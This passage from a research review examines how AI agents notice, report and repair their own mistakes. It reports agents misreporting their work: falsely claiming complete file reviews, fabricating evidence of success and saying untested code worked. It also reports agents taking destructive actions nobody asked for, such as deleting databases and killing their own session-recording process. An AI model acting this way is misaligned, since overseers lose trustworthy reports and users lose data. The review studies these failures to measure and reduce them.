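In the other 172 repairs, the agent showed no sign of recognizing its error. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has enough information to choose between two products but keeps switching between their pages. It eventually picks the right one, which ends the pointless browsing, but it never indicates that the browsing was a mistake. Counting acknowledgements can therefore understate how often agents recover from their errors, although some of these agents may never have noticed anything wrong.

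When agents recognised and repaired an error, they usually recognised it about one step after making it. In one run, an agent searching for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" into it at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's website at step 8.

In the data from Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, about ten steps typically passed before the first sign of a decisive error. But typing in the wrong place changes the screen at once, while a false premise may have no visible effect for a long time. The one-step figure also covers only errors that agents recognised and repaired.

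Some evidence suggests that newer models do better. On tasks where all three computer-use models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model may have recognised more of its errors, but it may also have been better at fixing the ones it recognised.

### Does confidence fall when a run goes wrong?

An agent that notices a serious mistake should become less confident of success, even if it never names the mistake. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult software tasks. They had a second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimate the chance of success before, during and after the work. The second agent could read files but not run tests.

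| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reviewing the finished code change | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs in the change | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Agents' estimates of their chance of success fell during the runs, by about the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed. With Claude, they fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). The drop was therefore of little use as a warning that a run was going wrong.

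The reviews of finished changes were little better at separating successes from failures. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The reviews scored 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. These values are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks, but the overconfidence is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

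Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates for all three models. With GPT, estimates fell by almost the same amount for good and bad changes, so the reviewer became less overconfident but no better at telling them apart. With Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for bad changes than for good ones, which would be an improvement, but the differences were not statistically significant.

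In one case, a search for bugs caught an error that an ordinary review missed. The task required a new identifier to appear in the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs read further, found that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed. Both reviewers had access to the same files, so their estimates differed because of what they looked for.

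Training can make stated confidence more informative, though not necessarily because the agent learns to notice mistakes. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The reward for a stated confidence c was

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. On average, the agent earns the most by stating the true probability of success. Tested on recorded runs in AlfWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, another text game, the AUROC rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 before training to between 0.68 and 0.85 afterwards.

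Much of this gain could come from cues unrelated to any particular mistake. The step number and the length of the agent's reply alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 in the three environments. When Hathidara controlled for both, the trained agent's confidence was still somewhat predictive, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81.

Hathidara also trained the agent while it was acting, with several attempts at each task. The agent learned to recognise at the first step, before any feedback could reveal an error, which tasks it was likely to fail. Telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task remained much harder. That comparison is a more relevant test of whether the agent notices its mistakes, because task difficulty is the same in both attempts.

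A model's internal activity may contain more information about success than its output does. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several ways to predict the outcome of a run, in nine combinations of model and environment. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words were the weakest predictor, and methods based on its internal activity were the best in every combination. The models may still not have noticed their errors, since the activity could instead reflect how hard the task was.

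### What newer agents report about their work

An agent has one more chance to acknowledge a problem when it writes its final report. Newer models still often fail to do so, even when their own records contain the evidence.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, to review collections of files and say how they had scoped the review. The files were small enough to fit in each model's context. A file counted as covered if the agent had read even one line that appeared nowhere else.

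Agents left at least one file unreviewed in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They wrote a misleading final report in 622 of those runs (80.4%), falsely claiming a complete review in 409 and not mentioning the gap in 213. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3 of 59.

An agent that gives a misleading report may have noticed the gap and not said so. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made no judgement about intent. Either way, the user can't rely on the agent to disclose the problem. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

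The problem also occurs in everyday use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support.

In a separate set of cases, the agent admitted a problem after a user challenged its claim. One agent tried to fix a database with missing tables and reported that its change ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent could have reread its code at any time, but did so only after the user objected. It then found that the code was discarding every database command because each block of commands began with a comment.

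Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims in this second set, and 69% of them overstated success. But these cases can't show how often agents notice such problems unprompted, because the researchers chose cases in which the user challenged the agent and the agent admitted the problem.

Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output, but it had never run that version. The sample is small, but it suggests that a specific admission of failure is worth taking seriously, though a general drop in confidence may not be.

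### Unsafe actions that agents did not acknowledge

Some mistakes do damage without preventing the agent from solving its task. Rahman and colleagues searched all 2,518 of their runs for such actions, including the successful runs. They used a language model to assess each candidate action in the context of the whole run, and found the 65 unsafe actions mentioned earlier, three quarters of which were irreversible. None was necessary for the task, and the agents took 97% of them without acknowledging any risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

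Two runs counted as solved even though the agent made a mistake in each. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In the other, the agent killed the process that was recording its own session.

Unsafe actions appear to be rare, but their exact frequency is uncertain because the two judging models disagreed most on this question. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action.

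Even a perfect reflection step right after the action could not have undone about three quarters of the damage, though it could have warned the user and perhaps stopped the agent from doing more. To prevent the loss, the agent would have needed to check before acting, for example, what the directory contained and whether another copy existed. Reflect before Act doesn't necessarily provide this check, because it reviews earlier actions while proposing the next one.

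The check would also need to cover more than progress on the task. Annotators had labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, because they judged steps by whether they led the task astray. A reflection step that checks only whether the agent is getting closer to its goal could easily approve the same actions. And an agent that reflects only after a failed attempt will never review the damage done in a successful run.

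## When does a response to an error rescue the run, and when does it do harm?

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents often recovered from mistakes without noticing them and often failed to recover from mistakes they noticed. In bug fixing, the agents' reasoning overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet the agents solved 72% of the tasks in which they made a mistake. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of such tasks.

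### How feedback from the environment helps

A bug-fixing agent can usually run the project's tests. If its edit was wrong, a test may fail, or the program may crash and print a traceback, which lists the lines of code that led to the crash. The agent can then correct the code without writing that its earlier edit was a mistake, and a passing test confirms the correction. Rahman and colleagues argue that terminal agents lack such rich feedback, so they rarely go from suspecting an error to confirming a repair.

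Terminal tasks were also harder. The published counts imply that agents solved about 37% of them, compared with about 75% of the bug-fixing tasks. But difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the contrast. In bug fixing, agents solved about 78% of tasks when annotators marked no mistake and 72% when they marked one, a difference of about 6 percentage points. In terminal tasks, they solved about 52% and 19%, a difference of more than 30 points.

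This fits the feedback explanation but doesn't prove it, because mistakes in terminal tasks may be more concentrated in the hardest ones. A direct experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without the tests and error messages. The choice of harness seems to matter less. Rahman and colleagues found the general pattern under all four harnesses they examined, and the differences between harnesses corresponded to the tasks each one had run.

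Within each kind of task, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery. In bug fixing, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed. In terminal tasks, they recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. These rates don't average out to the overall 72% and 19%, presumably because the judge could score only some of the runs. Pooling the two kinds of task makes noticing look harmful, because most of it happened in terminal tasks, where few runs recovered either way.

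Noticing an error may still be useful. Some agents may have noticed only when it was too late to help, and agents may also be more likely to notice serious errors, which are harder to repair.

Still, the results suggest that failing to notice mistakes is only part of the problem. Of the runs with a first mistake, 69.5% failed. In about one in five of these failures (13.7% of all runs with a first mistake), the agent never noticed the mistake and kept going. In many of the other failures, the agent acknowledged at some point that something had gone wrong but couldn't fix it.

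### Repairs that worked and repairs that didn't

Successful runs contain errors too. In 71% of the 610 successful terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of an error, such as an error message, were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%).

In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one sign of an error before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it.

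The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents that failed. Successful runs have no lock-in, so their agents had the whole run to respond. In failed runs, lock-in came a median of one step after the decisive error, and in 39% of them there was no step in between. The first visible sign typically appeared around step 16, but lock-in typically came around step 12, so in many failed runs the agent had nothing to respond to until it was too late. Comparing only runs where a sign appeared before lock-in would better show how much the agents' responses mattered.

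Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long agents spend on a repair. A long repair may be good reason to question the diagnosis, but the figures don't show that stopping earlier would help. An agent stops once a repair works but otherwise continues until it gives up or the run ends, so failed repairs would tend to be longer even if every agent worked equally well.

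After lock-in, agents in failed runs mostly did one of five things:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

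Agents wasted the most steps when they repaired the wrong problem. In these runs the agent recognised that something was wrong but misjudged the cause, then made a series of repairs that each looked reasonable. Similarly, in the `sudo` run the agent worked around a permission problem that probably didn't exist. More reflection on workarounds wouldn't have helped unless the agent had also questioned whether it lacked permission.

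Fabricated success occurred in 26% of failed runs, which is more than the table suggests, because it often accompanied another main behaviour. In 84% of those cases it began at or after lock-in, and Zhao and colleagues infer that failure leads agents to fabricate success, rather than the reverse. That seems plausible, but the labels may exaggerate the pattern. An agent that has started to fake a result has usually stopped trying to achieve it, so annotators had a reason to place lock-in at the step where the fabrication began.

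These late fabrications of success mainly mislead whoever reads the final report, while the invented facts that started many failures in the teams studied by Wang and colleagues misled the agents themselves.

### Responses that keep the wrong belief

In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent responded to trouble, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the wrong belief or other faulty state, and only 4 removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the agent's next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the agent soon ended up in another version of the same loop.

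In the `cd` run, for example, the agent might have responded to git's error by planning to save the pages one at a time. This would have been a new plan, but each attempt would have failed because the agent would still have been in the wrong folder.

A sample of failed runs makes agents look worse at responding to errors than they are, just as it does for the rates of noticing. The 34 responses show what unsuccessful responses have in common, but not how often responses succeed.

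Another possible response is to return the agent to an earlier point. Wang and colleagues used their annotating model to judge whether restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough. The answer was yes for 35 of the 95 runs. In the 56 runs with a faulty plan, task description or stopping rule, the agent would have carried the fault into the new attempt. In the other 4, the error had spread to state that the agent shared with others. Nobody reran the agents to check these judgements.

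### The same run with and without a fresh look

These studies compare different runs, so they can't show whether a response changed the outcome. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by continuing the same run in two ways. The agent, a fairly small open model called Qwen3-14B, played the household-chore game AlfWorld under a ReAct-style harness. The model always chose its most likely next word, which removed the usual randomness between runs.

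The agent first attempted each task normally. In a second run, a quarter of the way through, the harness replaced one observation with the observation from two actions earlier. This didn't change the game itself, so the agent now had a *stale* description of its surroundings. After zero, one, two or four more actions, the harness split the run into two copies. One continued without intervention. In the other, the harness ran a `look` command and added the current observation to the context, which Xiao and colleagues call a refresh.

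Up to the split, the two copies had the same history and game state, so any difference in their outcomes came from the refresh. A *rescue* is a task that only the refreshed copy solved, and a *harm* is one that only the other copy solved. For comparison, the harness also split runs in which it had not changed the observation.

Over 106 tasks, the results were as follows:

| Observation before the refresh | Rescues | Harms | Change in success (points) | 95% confidence interval |
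|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 | −9.4 to 0.9 |
| Stale | 17 | 10 | +6.6 | −2.8 to 16.0 |

With stale observations, the refresh changed the outcome of 27 tasks but raised the number solved by only 7, so the success rate alone would not show most of the effect. The harms with correct observations are harder to explain, because the refresh only gave the agent another true description of its surroundings. The extra text may have led the model away from actions that would have worked, and the refresh also used one of the 64 actions allowed.

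These counts give a rough idea of when it pays to refresh every run. Let s be the share of runs with a stale observation. Refreshing gains 7 tasks in 106 when the observation is stale and loses 4 in 106 when it is correct, so it pays on average if

7s − 4(1 − s) > 0,

which means s > 4/11, or about 36%. In an application where fewer than a third of runs had a stale observation, refreshing every run would do more harm than good on these figures.

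That threshold is very uncertain, because both confidence intervals include zero. In a second set of 100 tasks, refreshing made no difference on average with correct observations and added 4 points with stale ones, so on those figures refreshing every run would do no harm on average. Counting only the 93 tasks in the first set that the agent solved when left alone raises the threshold for an immediate refresh to 46%.

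There is somewhat better evidence that a refresh is more useful when the observation is stale. Among those 93 tasks, the effect of an immediate refresh was 14.0 points more favourable with stale observations than with correct ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 24.7). In the second set of 100 tasks, the difference was only 4 points (interval −5 to 14).

Waiting a few actions before refreshing made little difference. The advantage with stale observations was between 14 and 18 points at every delay Xiao and colleagues tested. By contrast, the terminal agents that Zhao and colleagues studied typically had about one step before lock-in. Mistakes in AlfWorld are usually reversible, so a late response may still work there when it wouldn't in a terminal.

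### A fresh observation or a fresh plan

On 67 other tasks, Xiao and colleagues compared the refresh with two variants. In one, the harness carried out the same `look` command but hid the result from the agent. In the other, a form of unaided reflection, it prompted the agent to reconsider its next actions without looking again. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, compared with simply continuing.

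| Response | Correct observation, no delay | Stale observation, after four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh | −9.0 | +13.4 |
| Refresh with the result hidden | −6.0 | +10.4 |
| Replanning from the existing context | −14.9 | +1.5 |

The two columns differ in delay as well as in the observation, so the safest comparison is between responses within the same column. Replanning did worst in both. With stale observations, it gained one task in 67, while the refresh gained nine. With correct observations, it lost ten and the refresh lost six.

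At first sight, this is what the limit on unaided reflection would predict, since only the refresh supplies new information.

The result with the hidden observation casts doubt on that reading. The full refresh rescued ten tasks, and the hidden version rescued eight of the same ten. Xiao and colleagues also compared the two directly on the 65 tasks where both were possible, and the full refresh was ahead by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 10.8). Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the agent seeing the new observation.

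One reason may be that the refresh added little new information. By then, the agent had acted four times since the stale observation and had presumably received a correct observation each time, so the evidence against the false description was probably already in its context.

That still doesn't explain why the hidden refresh helped. The interruption may have moved the agent off a failing course, since a model that always picks its most likely next word will otherwise continue the same way every time. But a request to replan is also an interruption, and it hardly helped. Inserting a neutral message without a `look` command would be a useful further test. The experiment shows that a refresh rescued more runs than it harmed in these conditions, but without such a test it doesn't show that new evidence was the reason.

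### Refreshing only when it is likely to help

Since a refresh can harm a healthy run, Xiao and colleagues built a small program that decides when to use one, the Causal Intervention Router (CIR). From features of the run so far, such as repeated actions or an observation that doesn't fit the last action, it estimates three probabilities:

- p_err, the chance that the agent has received a faulty observation
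- p₀, the chance that the run succeeds if the agent simply continues
- p₁, the chance that it succeeds after a refresh now

CIR then weighs a possible rescue against a possible harm:

u = (1 − p₀)·p₁ − λ·p₀·(1 − p₁)

The first term is large when the run looks likely to fail without a refresh and succeed with one, and the second is large in the opposite case. With λ = 1, the formula reduces to p₁ − p₀, the expected gain in the chance of success. Xiao and colleagues set λ = 2, which counts harm double. For example, if a run has a 60% chance of success without a refresh and 75% with one, the first term is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 and the second is 2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.30. The score is then zero, so when the chance of success without a refresh is 60%, a refresh must be expected to raise it by at least 15 points before CIR will use it.

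CIR refreshes only if this score is at least zero, the estimated chance of a faulty observation is at least 87.6%, and the estimated chance of failure is at least 5.2%. It checks after one, two and four actions and refreshes at most once per run.

Xiao and colleagues fitted CIR on the 93 tasks and tested it on 75 others. They ran each of the 75 under four conditions: a correct observation, one that was one action old, one that was two actions old, and one that the harness had replaced with a message saying it was unavailable. Across the 300 runs, CIR raised success from 70.33% to 73.33% (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.67 to 5.67 points). It rescued 11 runs and harmed 2. Most of the gain came from observations that were two actions old, where success rose from 60.0% to 69.3%. In runs where the observation was correct, CIR never triggered a refresh, so it did no harm.

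CIR's improvement over never refreshing is fairly well supported, but it is less clear that estimating the benefit of a refresh was worthwhile. A simpler program refreshed whenever the observation looked suspicious, which happened about as often as CIR refreshed. It gained 2.0 points, with 6 rescues and no harms. CIR's lead of 1.0 point over this program has a confidence interval from −0.7 to 2.7.

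The test conditions also favoured CIR. Three quarters of the runs contained a planted error, probably far more than in ordinary use. If one run in ten had an observation two actions out of date and the rest were correct, the same results would imply a gain of only about 0.9 points. A repeated observation is also an unusually easy fault for a program to spot. A false premise such as "I am inside the repository" may leave no comparable trace in the features CIR uses.

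### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Even a good detector can lower an agent's success rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model to predict, during a run, whether the agent would fail. This critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks, far better than the self-reviews by coding agents described earlier. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and warned the agent that it was likely to fail. Neither response told the agent what was wrong.

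Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence, which gave four versions. The table shows the success rate without the critic and then the best result from the four versions.

| Agent's model | HotpotQA | GAIA | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
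| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On the two question-answering benchmarks, even the best version never improved on the agent alone, and with MiniMax-M2.1 it scored 25 to 30 points lower. In AlfWorld, where the agents rarely succeeded on their own, the best version helped slightly with every model.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this with much the same arithmetic as for revised single answers, applied to whole runs. Let p now be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that become successes with the intervention, and d the share of the agent's successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is

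p·r − (1 − p)·d,

and it is positive only if p > d / (r + d).

The paper suggests estimating these rates on a small pilot before using a critic. In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 AlfWorld tasks, the agent alone failed about 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and broke about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, it helps only if the agent alone fails more than about 82% of tasks, as it did here. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best gain was 2.8 points.

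A larger critic is unlikely to solve the problem. Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic with 14 billion parameters, and it predicted failure no better than one with 0.6 billion, probably because they had too little varied training data. They also estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would add only 4 to 8 points. They think the main obstacle is the agent's limited ability to use a correction in the middle of a run.

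The critic's AUROC rests on 1,372 samples from only 21 held-out tasks, so the critic may be less accurate on new tasks. Vasudev and colleagues also compared separate runs rather than two copies of the same run. An agent that succeeds by luck once may fail the next time without any intervention, which would count towards the disruption rate d, just as a lucky second attempt would count towards the recovery rate r. The pilot's d of 56% is based on only five or six successes (11% of 50 tasks). The losses with MiniMax-M2.1 are much too large to be due to chance, but the separate rates of recovery and disruption are less reliable than the overall change.

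### When a response pays

A response to an error involves a judgement that something is wrong and an attempt to put it right, and either can fail. Their effects can be separated by splitting r and d into two factors each:

net gain = q·h·c − (1 − q)·f·b

The letters have different meanings from those in the formula for single answers earlier:

- q is the share of runs in a wrong state, meaning here that they will fail if nothing changes.
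- h is the hit rate, the chance that the reviewer flags such a run.
- c is the repair rate, the chance that the response then saves it.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the reviewer flags a run that would have succeeded.
- b is the damage rate, the chance that the response then ruins it.

The response pays if q is greater than f·b / (h·c + f·b).

A run can contain an error and still not be in a wrong state in this sense. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, for example, 63 of the 93 runs with a stale observation would have succeeded without a refresh. After a delay of one action, the refresh saved 15 of the other 30 runs and ruined 4 of the 63. Every run was refreshed, so h and f were both 1. The repair rate was 50%, the damage rate was 6.3% and the net gain was 11.8 percentage points.

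With correct observations, all 93 runs would have succeeded without the refresh, and the refresh made 6 of them fail (6.5%). So at this delay, the refresh was about equally risky for a run that would otherwise have succeeded, whether or not its observation was stale. It helped overall only with stale observations, because only then were there failing runs to save.

An invented example shows how the balance between rescue and harm changes as agents improve. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of failing runs and 10% of healthy ones, and the response rescues half of the flagged failing runs and ruins a fifth of the flagged healthy ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 runs by a weaker agent, which fails 30% of its tasks, and 1,000 by a stronger one, which fails 5%.

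| Illustrative figures, per 1,000 runs | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail | 300 | 50 |
| Failing runs flagged | 180 | 30 |
| Failing runs saved | 90 | 15 |
| Runs that would succeed | 700 | 950 |
| Healthy runs flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Healthy runs ruined | 14 | 19 |
| Net change in successes | +76 | −4 |

The same reviewer and response help the weaker agent but slightly harm the stronger one, because they produce a net gain only when the agent's failure rate is above 6.25%. For the stronger agent, halving the false alarms would raise the net change from −4 to about +5, and flagging every failing run would raise it to +6.

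Good feedback from the environment can improve several of these rates. A failing test raises the hit rate, a passing test makes a false alarm less likely, and a traceback can raise the repair rate by pointing to the faulty line. If the agent replans but keeps the wrong belief, the repair rate is low however early it notices the problem.

Agents also repair many errors without help, so a reviewer that flags every error will interrupt some runs that were about to recover. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, a system to predict whether an agent will repair a given error by itself. It combines patterns from past recoveries with a language model's assessment of the current error, the task and the agent's behaviour. Its advantage over simpler methods was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where asking a language model directly gave competitive predictions.

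The false-alarm rate in the formula applies to a whole run, so for an agent that reflects at every step, it can be much higher than the rate per step. If reflection wrongly flags a sound step 2% of the time, and these false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one over 30 sound steps is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Most false alarms may do no damage, since an agent can reconsider a sound step and then carry on as before. But reflection that looks accurate when tested on single steps could still disturb nearly half of the runs that were going well.

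## Can reflection catch a misread screen or scene?

An agent that works in a terminal receives its observations as exact text, though it may misinterpret a message such as `sudo: not found`. An agent that works from images must first identify what the image shows, so it can make a mistake before it has any message to interpret.

The step-by-step studies of first mistakes provide little evidence about misread screens or scenes. Even the "computer use" part of TRAVERSE, the benchmark from Rahman and colleagues, consists of terminal tasks.

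To use a screen, an agent has to recognise what is on it, give the coordinates to click, and then judge whether the screen changed as intended. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows a phone agent getting each of the first two steps wrong. It opened Google Calendar when the task called for Simple Calendar Pro, and it clicked an alarm's time instead of the switch beside it. Both times it noticed the mistake at the next step and went back. An agent can also misjudge whether the screen changed as intended, and then it may not notice its other mistakes.

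### How a misplaced drag became a false belief

*Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to move a table to the bottom of a slide. The agent opened the slide and clicked the table, and green handles appeared. When it dragged downward, something on the slide moved, and the reflection step recorded the drag as a success.

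The table was still above the text. Ma and colleagues think the drag probably caught the wrong object or the wrong selection. The plan was sound, and something had moved, but the reflection step wrongly treated this as evidence that the table had moved. The agent selected and dragged again, the reflection step approved again, and the task failed.

Unlike the empty output in the `cd` run, the new screenshot contained evidence of the error. It showed the table above the text, so a more careful comparison could have caught the mistake.

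In a second run of the same task, a better reflection step caught a similar error. It detected that the text had moved instead of the table and marked the drag as failed. But the agent didn't undo the drag, and it eventually saved the slide with the wrong layout.

### Comparing the screen before and after

The usual reflection step for these agents goes back at least to *Mobile-Agent-v2* (2024), in which a separate reflection agent looks at the phone's screen before and after each operation and gives one of three verdicts. An operation is "erroneous" if it led to an unrelated page, "ineffective" if it changed nothing, and "correct" if it met expectations. After an erroneous operation, the system returns to the previous page. It leaves erroneous and ineffective operations out of the history so that the agent won't imitate them. *AppAgent v2* (2024) has a similar prompt with four verdicts.

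Many current systems divide the work between a planner, an operator that carries out the action, and a reflector. Ma and colleagues write the reflector's job as

R = f(P, A, S_before, S_after),

where P is the current sub-goal, A is the action and each S is a screenshot. This is grounded reflection, because the second screenshot is new evidence.

*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps an agent to see the result of its action. The agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL-7B, checks each result and can go back and choose another action. On Mobile3M, a recorded map of pages from 49 phone apps, it reached the right final page in 48.5% of tasks without this mechanism and 54.1% with it. When the checker saw only the old page with the intended action drawn on it, the figure was 49.2%, so nearly all of the gain depended on seeing what the action had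 done.

A new screenshot helps only if the reflector reads it correctly. Ma and colleagues examined 223 failed desktop runs by an agent built on GUI-Owl-32B, a model specialised for graphical interfaces. They attributed 61 of them (27%) to wrong judgements by the reflector. In 43 of the 61, the reflector misidentified what changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified the change but drew the wrong conclusion.

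The reflector can reject a step that worked or approve one that did damage. In one task, the agent had to turn the "2" in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked beside the 2, and a thin text cursor appeared there. The reflector reported no change and called the click a failure, so the agent repeated it three times and got stuck. In another task, the agent typed a course into the right cell of a timetable but deleted the contents of other cells. The reflector checked only the target cell and approved the step.

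The harness may have contributed to the timetable error. To replace text, it double-clicks, presses Ctrl+A and then presses Delete. In a spreadsheet, Ctrl+A selects the whole sheet unless a cell is open for editing. Ma and colleagues don't say whether this happened, but it would explain how typing in one cell emptied others.

### Why a second look can repeat the misreading

If the same model acts and reflects, it may misread the second screenshot in the same way as the first. Suppose a model misreads 10% of screens. If its errors on a second reading were independent of those on the first, both readings would be wrong only 1% of the time. If it repeated 80% of its first mistakes, both would be wrong 8% of the time, and the check would catch few errors.

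An experiment by Wu, Ma and colleagues suggests that such repetition is a problem. They asked models to find an element on a screen, told them when the location was wrong, and let them try twice more. A model with ordinary training on graphical interfaces found the right place 83.6% of the time at first and 84.8% after both retries. Three separate attempts without feedback included at least one right answer 87.2% of the time. The model therefore corrected about 7% of its errors after warnings, while fresh attempts would have corrected about 22%. A version of the model trained on tasks that involve reflection corrected about 30% of its errors after warnings.

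Ordinary training on graphical interfaces may weaken a model's ability to notice failure. Wu, Ma and colleagues showed models two screenshots and the stated purpose of an action, and asked whether the action had achieved it. InternVL2.5-8B, a general model, recognised 51% of the failures. After ordinary interface training it recognised only 22% of them, although it accepted 94% of the successes. With reflection tasks added to the training, it recognised 94% of the failures and accepted 82% of the successes. Developers train interface models mostly on successful runs, which may teach the models to expect actions to work.

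The reflector may also receive a worse image than the acting model. In the phone tests in *Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the acting model received full-size screenshots, typically 1080 by 2400 pixels, but the harness shrank the reflector's copies to 460 by 1024, about 18% of the pixels. Guo and colleagues didn't test other sizes, but a text cursor like the one in the "H2O" task could easily become hard to see.

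### Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reading

Evidence-First Reflection, the reflector that Ma and colleagues propose, starts with a simple program that compares two screenshots without using a vision model. The program finds the pixels that changed and draws numbered boxes around those regions on both screenshots. A vision model then describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant ones, such as the clock advancing a minute. Its input at this stage includes where the agent clicked but not why, so that expectations don't bias the description. The model receives the intended action only after this step, and then judges whether the action succeeded.

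On OSWorld-Verified, a set of Linux desktop tasks, the GUI-Owl-32B agent solved 37.9% of tasks with the usual reflector and 44.8% with the new one. Adding only the boxes raised the figure to 38.1%, while describing the changes before judging, without boxes, raised it to 42.1%. A description can leave out details that matter to the judgement, and when the model made its final judgement from the description without the screenshots, the agent solved 34.3% of tasks, fewer than with the usual reflector.

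Other signals come from the software behind the screen. Many programs provide an *element tree*, a list of their buttons and fields with names, positions and states. It can show that a switch is off even when the model reads it as on. Similarly, the reflection agent in *TaskAudit* (2025) reads the transcript of a screen reader, the software that describes a screen aloud for blind users, and judges from it whether the operation had the expected result. Such text can also be wrong, for example if a developer has mislabelled a button.

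The agent can also check the system's state directly. In the slide task, it could read the table's position from the saved file. Wu, Ma and colleagues scored training runs this way, using programs that read the phone's settings and databases. These checks are accurate, but someone usually has to write one for each type of task.

If neither source is available, the agent can get a new view by zooming in, scrolling or reopening the file. This is more useful than looking at the same image again, because the new view may show details that weren't visible in the first. Ma and colleagues tested agents that worked only from screenshots, so their results don't show how much an element tree or a check of the system's state would help.

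Better evidence can't help a reflector that misinterprets it. In one task, the agent had to save a picture as `export.jpg`. The new reflector saw that the name had become `export.jpg.jpg`, decided that the extra ending was normal system behaviour, and let the agent continue.

### How much reflection raises success

The studies below make different comparisons. Ma and colleagues compare two kinds of reflector, so the gains they report are in addition to any the usual reflector provides.

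| Study | Benchmark and acting model | Comparison | Success | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Gao and colleagues | Mobile3M, Qwen2-VL-7B | Without and with backtracking | 48.5% → 54.1% | About twice the time per step |
| Wu, Ma and colleagues | Their own harder Android tasks, InternVL2.5-8B | Without and with reflection in the later training | 14.6% → 34.7% | More training |
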